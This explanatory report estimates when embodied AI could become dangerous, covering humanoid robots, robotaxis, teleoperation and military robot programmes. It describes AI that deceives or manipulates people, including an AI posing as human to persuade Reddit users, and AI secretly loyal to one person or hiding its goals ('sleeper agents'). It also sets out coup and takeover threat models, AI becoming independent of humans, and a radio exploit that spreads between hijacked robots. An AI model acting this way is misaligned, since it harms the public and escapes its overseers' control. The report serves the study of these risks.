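# Robot armies, humanoid robots and missed robotics forecasts: estimating when embodied AI could become dangerous

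## Robots, autonomy and the phrase "robot army"

On the American carmaker Tesla's quarterly earnings call on 22 October 2025, chief executive Elon Musk told investors that he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" unless he had a strong influence over it. A shareholder had asked what stood in the way of selling Optimus, Tesla's humanoid (roughly human-shaped) robot. Most of Musk's answer was about engineering, including the difficulty of making the hand and a supply chain that does not yet exist. He then said that his "biggest concern" was building the robots and then losing his post, and that he wanted "not control, but a strong influence", according to AlphaStreet's transcript of the call.

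The influence Musk wanted was voting power. He held about 13 percent of Tesla and put the right share somewhere in the "mid-20s", enough to carry weight but, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025), "not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane". Shareholders were about to vote on a pay plan that offered him up to $1 trillion over ten years and a stake of about a quarter if Tesla met a list of targets, including delivering a million Optimus robots, according to a Wired passage reprinted in The Autopian's *Tesla's Quarterly Earnings Call Ends With Discussion About What's Most Important*. They approved it on 6 November 2025, according to *Tesla shareholders approve $1 trillion pay package for Musk* (Sasipornkarn, 2025). In September 2026, the US securities regulator cleared a company programme for automatically voting small investors'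 shares with the board, according to *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board* (Lambert, 2026).

### Two meanings of "robot army"

Musk said nothing about weapons when he discussed Optimus on that call. Michigan Public (2025) described Optimus as a robot for factories and homes, and reported that Musk imagines one for every person on Earth, all running Tesla software. *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*, a CNN report published by KSL, reported that in December 2026 he was still promising that such machines would take over virtually all physical work. In this commercial sense, a robot army is a very large fleet of working machines under one owner's control.

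In its older, plainer military sense, "robot army" means robots built to fight. These include armed drones and uncrewed ground vehicles, which are wheeled or tracked machines that a soldier usually steers from a distance.

An estimate of when robots could become dangerous will be unreliable if it mixes the two senses of "robot army". A fighting machine can kill as soon as an army fields it, even if there are only a few and a person controls each one. A fleet of factory and household robots becomes a comparable threat only if the robots are capable and numerous, and someone (or some AI) turns their shared software to harmful use. We can therefore learn very little about armed drones from humanoid sales, or about Optimus from losses to drones at the front. Electrek's *Elon Musk says he needs $1 trillion to control Tesla's robot army* was openly hostile to Musk and treated the idea of him commanding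 such a fleet as alarming, but still acknowledged that Optimus had shown nothing that would frighten a fighting force.

### Embodied AI and its bodies

Both senses fall under embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a car, a drone or a robot. Perlo, Robey and Barez (2025), in *Embodied AI*, contrast it with "virtual" AI, such as a chatbot, which has no body. They sort the risks of embodied AI into physical, informational, economic and social ones, including deliberate injury, mass surveillance and the disruption of whole economies. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, treats safety as a property of the entire loop of perceiving, thinking and acting. This matters because a driverless car that mistakes a lorry for open sky acts on the error within a fraction of a second, whereas a chatbot's mistake can be harmless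 until a person acts on it.

Robots come in a handful of main forms:

- **Arms** stand fixed to a floor or bench and repeat precise motions. Car factories have used them for decades.
- **Wheeled robots** range from warehouse carts to driverless taxis. A robotaxi is a robot in every sense that matters here.
- **Four-legged robots** can manage stairs and rough ground, and companies use them mainly for inspection and patrol.
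- **Humanoids** usually have two arms and two legs, though some makers put the upper body on wheels.
- **Drones** fly without a pilot aboard, which spares them the problems of footing and, mostly, of touching things.

Stairs, door handles and tools already fit the human body, so one humanoid robot could in principle do many jobs. The main objection is cost. RJ Scaringe, who heads the carmaker Rivian and chairs a company that makes factory robots, told CNN that every degree of freedom (each independent way a joint can move) needs its own motor, actuator, gearbox and motor drive. His factory robots therefore have no legs. The head of another robotics company, whom CNN did not name, would use wheels on flat floors and four legs outdoors. Scaringe has a competing design to sell, but his point about parts is valid regardless. AI can therefore gain a large physical presence even if humanoids fail,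 and a count of humanoids alone would miss it.

Many newer robots, especially humanoids, run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. People made many of these recordings by steering the robots themselves. In use, the network produces a short sequence of commands for the joints or gripper, takes in new images, and produces the next sequence. One network can learn many tasks without an engineer writing a program for each, but the robot recordings it needs are far scarcer than text.

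A robot's software also has to respond quickly enough to events around it. On the October 2025 call, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said that a model on a server can take any amount of time to reason, while a car has to decide in real time on its onboard computer. Musk said the models in Tesla's cars were roughly 5 to 10 percent of the size of Grok, the chatbot model of his company xAI. Progress in the largest AI models therefore does not transfer directly to machines that must react immediately without relying on a data centre.

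### Levels of driving automation

Driverless cars have the longest public record of any robot in open surroundings, and they have a standard vocabulary. SAE International, an association of engineers, defines it in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which grades automation from 0 to 5 by how the driving is divided between the person and the system.

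| Level | Who drives | Who copes when something fails | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | No automation to limit |
| 1 | Human, with help on steering or speed | Human | Set conditions |
| 2 | Human watches the road; system handles steering and speed | Human | Set conditions |
| 3 | System | Human, when the system asks | Set conditions |
| 4 | System | System | Set conditions |
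| 5 | System | System | Anywhere a skilled human could drive |

A car with Level 4 autonomy drives itself within set places and conditions, without needing a human to take over. SAE calls these limits the operational design domain, and they can cover road type, weather, time of day and speed. If part of the system fails or the car reaches the edge of its domain, it has to bring itself to a safe state, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on its hazard lights. Level 5 removes these limits, so the car must handle any road in its region of the world, in all conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage. That excludes conditions such as a white-out snowstorm.

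The two levels are much further apart than one step on a scale suggests. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, and a taxi that drives itself through mixed traffic in a large city also meets it. A forecast of "Level 4 by 2020" was therefore either already true when it was made or very ambitious, depending on the operating domain, which the forecaster may never have stated.

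A car's level also reflects what it was designed to do. SAE notes that no complete test could establish the level, so the manufacturer assigns it, and a prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even with a safety driver at the wheel. A company's claim to have Level 4 is therefore weak evidence of how well its car drives. Humanoids have no equally established scale, but the two questions behind the SAE levels apply to them reasonably well: who steps in when the machine fails, and where does it work?

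### Remote assistance and teleoperation

A human may still be involved when a car's driver's seat is empty. In remote assistance, a distant person advises a machine that otherwise acts by itself. SAE gives the example of a car that stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the system it can proceed. The car still does all the driving. In teleoperation, the distant person controls the machine's movements directly. SAE calls this remote driving because writers use "teleoperation" inconsistently, and it does not count remote driving as automation.

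The level of automation can depend on whether a person or the car performs a manoeuvre. In an example from SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), a car is Level 3 if it relies on a distant person to drive it through a passing manoeuvre, but Level 4 if it receives instructions and makes the pass itself.

The fullest public account of the practice is *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on answers from seven American companies. Markey wants federal rules for remote staff, and the report's tone reflects that, but the answers are the companies' own. Remote staff generally advise rather than steer, but Tesla's can take control and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Outsiders would most want to know how often remote staff step in, but all seven companies refused to disclose this.

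Staffing still puts a rough limit on how many robotaxis people could be driving remotely. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If each assistant handles one car at a time, they can attend to little more than 2 percent of the fleet at once, so they cannot be secretly driving it. Even so, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant.

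Network delay matters more for teleoperation. The companies that gave figures to Markey's staff reported average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and research cited in the report suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers about four metres in 300 milliseconds.

This distinction determines how much a video of a humanoid robot shows about its abilities. Electrek reported that people had teleoperated the Optimus robots at one of Tesla's big unveilings. Later, Optimus performed kung fu at a film premiere, and Musk told investors that nobody was controlling it. He may well be right, but Electrek noted that the robot had done the same routine in an earlier video, which suggests a script. A robot can play back a script without an operator, but doing so shows very little ability to respond to anything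 new.

Teleoperation also limits the size of a fleet. If each robot needs a person's full attention, running a million robots at once takes about a million operators. Armed forces can accept that ratio for a few thousand valuable machines, but it rules out the commercial robot army that Musk describes, which depends on the robots doing most of their work unattended.

### A demonstration, a product and wide deployment

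Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, shows that a robot's demonstration, first sales and wide deployment can be far apart, though people often treat them as one event. Tesla demonstrated the car in October 2024, when it gave guests short rides around a film-studio lot near Los Angeles. It opened invitation-only orders in November 2026 at $29,990. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reported that on 3 December 2026 Musk told shareholders that Tesla would sell "a few" that month and expected sales to scale up during 2027. The demonstration therefore came more than two years before the first planned sales, and wide deployment is still a target. Tesla staff still move stuck cars by remote control because the software that would let owners do it is unfinished.

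A forecast needs a resolution criterion, a written test that decides whether it came true. For example, a prediction in early 2024 that Tesla would have a car without a steering wheel by the end of 2025 would have come true if a ride around a film lot counts, but not if people had to be able to buy the car. Forecasts about Tesla's Optimus robot should likewise say whether a demonstration is enough or customers must have received robots. Customer deliveries are now planned for late 2027, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026).

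For danger from a commercial fleet, the most important date is that of wide deployment, and launch events are least informative about that date. Companies and armed forces are building robots in growing numbers, but most of the confident forecasts for driverless cars and humanoids have been missed. The number of existing machines is not enough by itself to estimate when embodied AI could do serious harm. The missed forecasts are a reason to assume later dates than those promised, but only while the causes of past delays persist, and much stronger AI might remove some of them.

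## Deciding which danger the estimate is about

When robots will become dangerous depends on which danger is meant. A militia with a dozen explosive drones is dangerous now. A general who wants to hold a capital city with machines needs to command thousands of them, of several kinds. An AI that could outlast humanity would also need mines, power stations and chip factories. Two people who agree on every fact about robots can therefore give dates decades apart if they have different harms in mind. The five dangers below differ in how many machines they require, what those machines must be able to do, and who must control them.

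### Robots used as weapons

This danger has the fewest requirements, and in its basic form it already exists. A state or armed group needs a machine that can carry an explosive or a gun to a target, and a person or program to guide it. One machine is enough, and it needs no legs, hands or understanding of language. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI hazards, reports that armed forces already use AI-enabled weapons in active conflicts, including Russia's Lancet drone, which carries a computing module for tracking targets by itself.

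A forecast about robot weapons needs a higher threshold. It could be based on scale, such as a thousand deaths in a single attack by a non-state group. Reaching that scale depends on cheap production and, as long as each drone needs a pilot, on the supply of pilots. The threshold could also be based on autonomy, such as an army whose machines routinely choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. That depends on software and on what commanders will accept.

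Cost and rivalry both give commanders reasons to accept autonomous weapons. The survey lists cost as one incentive and gives the example of Replicator, an American programme to field thousands of autonomous drones at a fraction of the price of traditional aircraft. On rivalry, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that once machines are faster and cheaper than human operators, a country that keeps the humans may look irresponsible. The paper offers an odd remedy. It suggests that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep people in charge of their weapons, since it has more to fear from machines with no compassion than from enemy soldiers.

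### A ruler whose forces cannot refuse

Soldiers and police sometimes refuse orders, and rulers have to reckon with that. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check and let a small group, or even one person, seize a country, including an established democracy. The argument has six steps:

1. Anyone who takes or holds power today needs the cooperation of many other people, including soldiers, officials and workers.
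2. AI and robots will become able to do those people's jobs, including the soldiers' jobs.
3. Whoever sets up the machines can make them loyal to one person, openly or in secret.
4. Armed forces that fear falling behind a rival will deploy such machines before adequate safeguards exist.
5. A plotter needs only part of the armed forces, provided that the rest do not intervene.
6. Once in power, the plotter can replace people who strike or resist, so a coup becomes much harder to undo.

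The claim that a coup needs only part of the armed forces comes from the history of ordinary coups. In *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), a podcast interview, Davidson drew on *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that a coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect that it will. Few of them want to fight their own side, and nobody wants to back the loser. Plotters therefore capture the radio station, announce that they have won, and count on everyone else's silence to make it believable. Davidson thought that secret loyalty in about 10 percent of an automated force could be enough if the other 90 percent would do nothing in a constitutional crisis. A plotter would then not have to wait for a wholly robotic army, so the danger could come earlier.

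Making robots openly loyal to one person would take little ingenuity. The American president is commander-in-chief, and no military drone has ever checked whether an order was lawful before following it. Davidson thinks an army of robots loyal to the president alone would clearly go against the intent of the US Constitution, but he is not confident that the text forbids one. Secret loyalty is technically harder. The head of an AI company could have a hidden allegiance trained into one generation of AI, which would then build it into the next, until systems with that allegiance were running military equipment. Davidson and his co-authors point out that researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

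For the final step, Davidson described a military government in Ghana that handed power back because the country was running badly and too many people had stopped cooperating. With capable enough AI, a government could replace those people. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) extends the point to taxes. Rulers who get their revenue from oil rather than taxes can already ignore their citizens, and full automation could put every government in that position.

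The step about loyalty is the most open to dispute. Whether a robot can refuse orders depends on its design, so one that "cannot refuse" reflects a choice by the buyer. *Law-Following AI* proposes designing AI agents to obey the law, and contrasts them with "AI henchmen" that would follow unlawful orders more readily than human officials do. Such a design would have to replace the restraints on human soldiers described in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law. If a president ordered soldiers to assassinate a rival, they would have a legal duty to refuse, and the threat of prosecution would give them a strong reason to do so, whereas nobody can meaningfully punish an AI.

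But a government may not want machines that refuse. In 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Anthropic opposed the use of its technology for mass surveillance of Americans, and did not think it ready to power weapons that fire without a human decision. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reported that the Pentagon wanted the models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, and that a judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had blacklisted the company illegally. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September. One judge dissented, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

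Even a developer that wants limits may have trouble enforcing them. Anthropic has acknowledged that its constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, does not govern military deployments, according to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026). The paper adds that American forces kept using Claude to process targets in Iran after a government-wide ban, because Claude was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove. Designing AI to refuse unlawful orders is therefore an answer to the coup argument, but probably only where a law requires it and someone outside the chain of command checks compliance.

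Just Security's *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy?* disputes the same step from the other side, arguing that an army that relies on complex AI systems may be harder to govern than a well-trained human one, because the systems behave unpredictably and hackers can manipulate them. A sensible plotter would therefore hesitate to rely on them. Filan made a similar point about the heads of AI companies, who have comfortable lives and would be foolish to risk them if there were even a one in 20 chance that the AI was secretly pursuing its own goals. Davidson agreed that this fear would make some companies hesitate. But a president who wrongly trusts a robot army can still carry out a coup and then lose the country to the AI. Unreliable machines should therefore make coup attempts rarer, but they don't reduce the harm an attempt would do.

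Davidson acknowledged to Filan that it is a simplification to imagine robots replacing human soldiers one for one. A real automated military would have hundreds of AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, with contractors and security staff checking the designs, so it might be impossible to make all of it secretly loyal to one company. This is a strong objection to the corporate coup scenario but a weaker one to a coup by a head of state, who can demand loyalty openly and call it the normal chain of command.

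Readers who replied to the report online added that a hacker impersonating a trusted leader could be as dangerous as a treacherous leader. They also warned that a cynical government could use the fear of coups as an excuse to install its allies in AI companies.

Robots would have to do more to create this danger than to be dangerous as weapons. A drone can kill a protester, but holding power means guarding buildings, searching homes, making arrests and clearing streets every day, in enough places to discourage any remaining human forces. A weaker version of the danger requires no robots. Loyal AI in government offices could strengthen surveillance, censorship and propaganda while human police still made the arrests, and Davidson cites Venezuela and Hungary as countries whose leaders weakened the checks on their power without advanced AI. Anyone making an estimate has to state whether it includes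 this version, because it could arrive much earlier.

### A commercial fleet turned to harm

A company that can update the software in all its robots can change what all of them do. So can a dishonest employee with the right access, or an intruder who breaks into the update system. The robots need no special abilities to cause harm this way, since a car that can steer around pedestrians can also be made to hit them.

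Researchers have found serious weaknesses in robots already on sale, most publicly in those made by the Chinese company Unitree. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, examined Unitree's small G1 humanoid and found sophisticated defences alongside critical vulnerabilities. That September, IEEE RAS reported in *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that a flaw could give an attacker control of many robots, and complained that robot companies barely discuss security in public. CIIRC, a Czech research institute, points in its overview *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots* to a publicly listed flaw in software that Unitree's humanoids share with its four-legged robots. An older model reportedly contained a backdoor, a hidden means of remote control. CIIRC cautions that nobody has independently reproduced the findings at scale across all versions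 of the software.

The most worrying result came in August 2026. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes how the researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months on the G1 and found a way to take full control of it by radio. A hijacked robot could then attack nearby G1s in the same way. Laflamme tried this with only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far an attack would spread in a warehouse full of them. An intruder could spy through the robot's cameras and microphones or disable its collision detection, which is a serious problem in a machine weighing about 90 pounds. Unitree fixed the part of the problem in its online service within about two months of learning of it, but the flaws in the robot's own software will take longer to fix.

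These studies show that an outsider can take over a robot and use it to help take over others. They do not show that mass harm is close. A hijacked G1 could badly hurt a child, but a few thousand of them, scattered among laboratories and lobbies, could not occupy a town. The danger depends on how many robots share the same software, how heavy and fast they are, and how close they work to people. By those measures, robotaxis are much more dangerous than humanoids, and any one of Waymo's cars can do far more damage than a G1. An attacker who breached Waymo's central systems would also not be limited by radio range, as Laflamme's attack was.

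Robots used in an attack would run out of charge and break down, and the people who normally charge and repair them would stop once they understood what was happening. Most of the harm would have to come in the first hours, before the owner or the authorities could shut the fleet down. A surprise attack by a large fleet would therefore become possible sooner than lasting control by one.

The same weakness would be worse in an automated army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that most attacks on an enemy's forces can only disable them, whereas a successful cyberattack on robotic forces would give the attacker control of them. A country could lose its weapons this way even if none of its leaders betrayed it.

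### AI that no longer depends on people

Today's AI would not last long without people to run the power stations, replace failed computer chips and make new ones. Self-sufficient AI and its machines could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots, debate when that might happen. Their estimates are decades apart.

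Self-sufficiency is not harmful in itself, but it would remove some of the protection people get from AI's dependence on them. An AI that killed everyone while it still relied on human engineers would soon stop working, so Cotra regards self-sufficiency as a likely requirement for AI to drive humanity extinct. This reasoning assumes that the AI wants to survive and judges its position correctly. If either assumption is wrong, the AI might kill everyone before it becomes self-sufficient.

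The physical requirements are by far the heaviest of the five. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, and suggests only thousands of them might have to be human. Lee thinks it would need far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs that still need them are scattered around the world. If a machine in a Chilean mine needs a person for 1 percent of its work, that person has to be in Chile. The robots would have to be durable and cheap to repair. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week does not help much if a person has to replace the motor. The AI would also have to know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine in a chip factory running.

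Cotra thinks AI could also reach that point without robots. A very capable AI might direct people and laboratory equipment to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In that case, counting humanoid robots would give no warning. Lee accepts that something like this may be possible but suspects it could take decades.

### Grave harm without robots

Some of the worst things AI could do require no robots. Hospitals, banks and power grids run on software that an attacker can reach over a network. Binder writes that the US government temporarily placed one Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, under export controls days after its release because its hacking abilities were so strong. The controls are evidence that a government treated the danger as present, but not of how much damage the model could have done.

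AI could help someone design or produce a dangerous pathogen. The work would still need a laboratory, but people could do it. Davidson ranks this below AI-enabled coups because few people want to kill everyone, defences can improve, and he thinks it would be hard to cause full extinction with a biological weapon. These are much weaker reasons to doubt an attack that kills a great many people than to doubt extinction.

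AI can also act through people, by persuading, paying or deceiving them. Davidson described from memory an experiment in which AI posted arguments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI scored close to the top percentile for persuasiveness. The forum forbids AI that poses as human, and Filan expected the researchers not to publish the study, so it is weak evidence.

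In the extreme case Cotra and Lee discuss, people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost, although he hopes people would refuse. A looser version of this already exists in war. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, the US military used Claude for intelligence assessments and to help identify targets in Iran, so a model without a body contributed to those strikes.

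### Does slow robotics mean low risk?

Several of the five dangers could cause serious harm without capable robots, so AI risk isn't necessarily far off just because robots are, though people often reason that way. Lee gives a respectable case that robots are far off. After years of reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots, he expects anything in the physical world to take longer than people think.

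If Lee is right, the inference holds best for AI that becomes self-sufficient through robots. It also holds for a ruler who wants to replace most of an army and police force with machines, and for harm from a very large fleet of humanoids. It fails for armed drones and robotaxis, which are already in use. It fails completely for cyberattacks, biological weapons, persuasion and people who carry out an AI's instructions. A ruler who uses AI to watch and censor while human police make the arrests doesn't have to wait for better robots either.

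Slow robotics still offers some protection. As long as AI needs human labour, people can withhold it, and a disaster is more likely to leave survivors with working infrastructure and some bargaining power. This is a good reason to estimate a later date for extinction than for other harms. The protection is weaker if an AI can recruit enough helpers, or if AI speeds up robotics. Binder argues that any AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot.

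| Danger | Machines needed | Abilities needed | Who must control them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots used as weapons | One or more; thousands for a large attack | Reach a target and strike it; a distant person can steer | A state or armed group |
| Power held through robots | Enough to deter the remaining human forces | Guard, search, arrest and clear crowds; follow unlawful orders | A ruler, company or faction |
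| Commercial fleet turned to harm | Probably thousands with shared software | Ordinary working abilities; driving is enough | The owner, an insider, an intruder or an AI |
| AI that no longer depends on people | Probably millions, plus mines, power stations and factories | Nearly all physical work, including building and repairing robots | The AI itself |
| Grave harm without robots | None | Hacking, biological design, persuasion or directing people | Anyone with access to capable AI, or the AI itself |

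## Judging military robot programmes

News reports often describe a prize-winning military prototype in the same excited language as a weapon in daily use. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Is the programme funded research, a trial, a purchase or use in combat?
2. Who steers the machine?
3. Who decides to fire?
4. How many exist?

A large purchase of robots is much better evidence than a research contract or a trial that an armed force expects to rely on them. A research contract pays a company to find out whether something works, and a trial lets the force try a few machines. Whether a robot steers itself and whether it fires without human approval are separate questions, because a machine can drive itself into position and then wait for a person to approve the shot. A count of a programme's robots should include only finished machines, since a production target is a forecast.

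### Foundation's Phantom

The best-known humanoid soldier is Phantom, made by Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco startup founded in 2024. The company has several research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force, together worth $24 million, but no production order, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son*. Foundation acquired some of the contracts by buying another company, Boardwalk. Tangermann (2026), in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying*, instead cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had recently signed a single $24 million Pentagon contract.

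Officials have confirmed little. A TIME article republished by The Independent (Uganda) (2026) quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying that the Pentagon is exploring prototypes of "militarized" humanoids to work alongside troops, which confirms the interest but not the amount. In November, Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) reported that federal records and experts dispute Foundation's claims about its contracts and battlefield deployments. Focal News is a small local outlet, but there is another reason for caution. Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, told Fox News in August that he was talking to almost every national security body, including the Department of Homeland Security. The department replied that it had no pilots or active prime contracts with Foundation, according to *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance*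 (2026).

Foundation sent two of its first Phantom model, the MK-1, to Ukraine in February 2026 for supply runs and reconnaissance, but has not tried the robot in combat. According to The Next Web, no humanoid has fired a weapon in a conflict. The trials were probably modest. Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?* (2026), which draws on BBC reporting, says the MK-1 has no battery, is not weatherproof, cannot get up after a fall and lacks the hand strength to fire a weapon. A robot that cannot get up again needs somebody nearby. The claim about the battery may be wrong, since The Next Web says the next model will have larger batteries.

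The robot's software and a human operator share control. A language model turns instructions into movements while a person supervises, and the company hopes to need less teleoperation over time. Foundation says that a person will always make the decision to kill, and Defense Mirror's *American Humanoid Robots to Battle Russian Soldiers on Ukrainian Frontline* reports that the company has promised to follow Pentagon rules on human authorisation. Nobody can judge that promise until the robot can pull a trigger. The closest it has come in public is loading a mortar in a May 2026 video, moving "gingerly" according to *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026). The Marine Corps also plans tests in which Phantoms learn to place explosives on doors.

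According to Tangermann, Pathak said in September that Foundation had rolled out around ten robots. Its targets were 40 in 2025, 10,000 in 2026 and 50,000 by the end of 2027. So with less than four months of the year left, it had rolled out about a thousandth of its 2026 target. Foundation also hopes to cut the price from about $150,000 to under $20,000.

The company's past claims are another reason to discount these targets. In 2024 CNBC reported that Foundation had raised money with exaggerated claims about General Motors, including a $300 million order. General Motors denied it, and co-founder Mike LeBlanc accepted the denial and said he was embarrassed. An estimate should also treat the company's more recent dates as a seller's hopes. Pathak told Semafor in April 2026 that he wanted to "validate this year and scale next year", and The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is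 testing humanoid robots* reported that the company wanted Phantom on American front lines within 18 months.

### The US Army's humanoid competition

In September 2026 the US Army named a humanoid robot called Alex as one of five prize winners in its xTechHumanoid competition. The headline of TechSpot's report, *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026), could give the mistaken impression that the Army had ordered armoured robots.

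The prizes were small by military standards. *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers* (Hepburn, 2025), an official Army announcement, lists prizes of $25,000 for each of up to ten finalists, $75,000 for each of up to two complete humanoids, and $30,000 for each of up to three winning subsystems. Winners could also compete for follow-on contracts from a pool of up to $1.25 million, enough to buy eight Phantom robots at their current price.

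The US Army received 103 proposals for its robot contest. Nine of the ten finalists demonstrated their technology at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, on 9 and 10 September, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國陸軍機器人競賽評選贏家 推進人形科技軍事探索* (2026). Only one of the winners listed in InternetUA's *Військові США обрали найкращих бойових роботів-гуманоїдів* (2026), which relays the Army's announcement, built a whole robot. Two of the others built power systems, one built touch sensors for fingertips, and one wrote software that turns a commander's intentions into robot actions. 商傳媒 reported that the military group behind the contest plans to work next on the power and energy limits of humanoids and other robots, so power is evidently one of the main constraints on these machines.

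Alex, from the non-profit Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, has 29 joints, motors that can withstand impacts, and a control system that combines AI with a human operator. Robert Griffin, who works at the institute, has warned that today's humanoids can't handle open-ended uncertainty, and that soldiers have already fooled AI systems with simple, unpredictable behaviour, according to Open Magazine. His institute builds humanoids and would gain from enthusiasm about them, so his caution deserves some weight.

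The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, described xTech as a way of surveying the industry and speeding up promising technology, which is a fair description of the humanoid contest. Terrill (2026) wrote in the defence press article *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* that mass production was still a long way off. The Army seems closer to buying robots of other shapes. In March 2026 it held a contest in Germany for ground robots, and one winning vehicle gained access to a ten-year contract through an Army purchasing marketplace, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army awards XTech win to ABRIS DG unmanned support vehicle*. This gives Army units a ready way to order the vehicle but doesn't commit them to buying it.

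### China's battlefield humanoids

*Robot Soldiers In The Making?* (Sruti, 2026) reported on 3 December that China had unveiled a military humanoid for reconnaissance, combat engineering and hazardous work. The robot appears to come from Norinco, a state-owned arms conglomerate. In August, Norinco had published material on a full-size humanoid called Fuxi, which it described as suitable for sentry duty, patrols and reconnaissance. The unveiling is not evidence that any army unit has received the robot.

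A September 2026 investigation by Baptista for Reuters provides better evidence, drawing on more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies, patents and company documents. It found that military research on humanoids had accelerated in 2025 and 2026, but found no evidence of an armed humanoid in any operational unit. In May 2025 the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, invited bids to supply one humanoid, with installation and training. In June 2026 it budgeted about $300,000 for a system to collect and label data for humanoids, including data on the terrain they could cross. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had filled the 2025 tenders. These are research purchases, too small to equip a fighting force.

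For now, people at least partly steer these robots. Norinco offers a teleoperation system for Fuxi, and NextGen Defense described a PLA demonstration in Nanjing in which a robot copied the movements of a person wearing motion sensors. A July 2025 article in the PLA's newspaper discussed how robots might receive permission to shoot a living target after a human had verified it. China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that AI weapons should stay under human control.

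The most detailed plan is an August 2025 study from the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA's leading research institution. Its researchers modelled an attack on an occupied building by two teams of soldiers with six robots divided between them. The robots would help clear the building floor by floor and room by room. They could be humanoids, robot dogs or uncrewed vehicles, so the plan does not depend on humanoids. The researchers used equipment they thought could be available in five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035. They did not specify what weapons the robots would carry or how the robots would treat civilians.

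Malcolm Davis, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, gave Reuters much the same range, saying that humanoids were not practical on the battlefield today but "could very well be" in five to ten years. Wang Yonghua of China's Academy of Military Sciences gave no date but said the timing would depend on technical breakthroughs, lower manufacturing costs and production on an industrial scale. China is well placed to achieve that scale, since its companies accounted for about 95 percent of humanoid shipments in 2025.

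Videos are a poor guide to how many robots China has. In December 2025, the PLA command facing Taiwan released an AI-generated montage of humanoids and robot dogs overwhelming the island's defences. The Next Web reports that France 24 found other viral clips of a Chinese humanoid army to be AI-generated too. Chinese researchers are also studying how to fight in cities with drones rather than humanoids. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* describes PLA-linked work on lethal, autonomous drone swarms for urban warfare, particularly in a conflict over Taiwan.

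### Why wheels and rotors come first

Ukraine is the best place to compare these machines, because drones and ground robots do real work there and humanoids have at least been taken there. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert quoted in RUSI's *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, said that ground robots regularly save soldiers' lives by evacuating the wounded, carrying supplies through dangerous areas and clearing mines, and that they are increasingly used to fight. They are valuable largely because drones have made it extremely dangerous for people to move near the front.

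Humanoids cost more than simpler robots, partly because they need so many motors. Researchers point out that the robots are also heavy and need frequent charging, according to Defense Mirror. Wheeled, tracked and four-legged robots have succeeded because they are simple, cheap and expendable, according to The Next Web. A commander who expects to lose machines every week can afford very few humanoids at $150,000 each.

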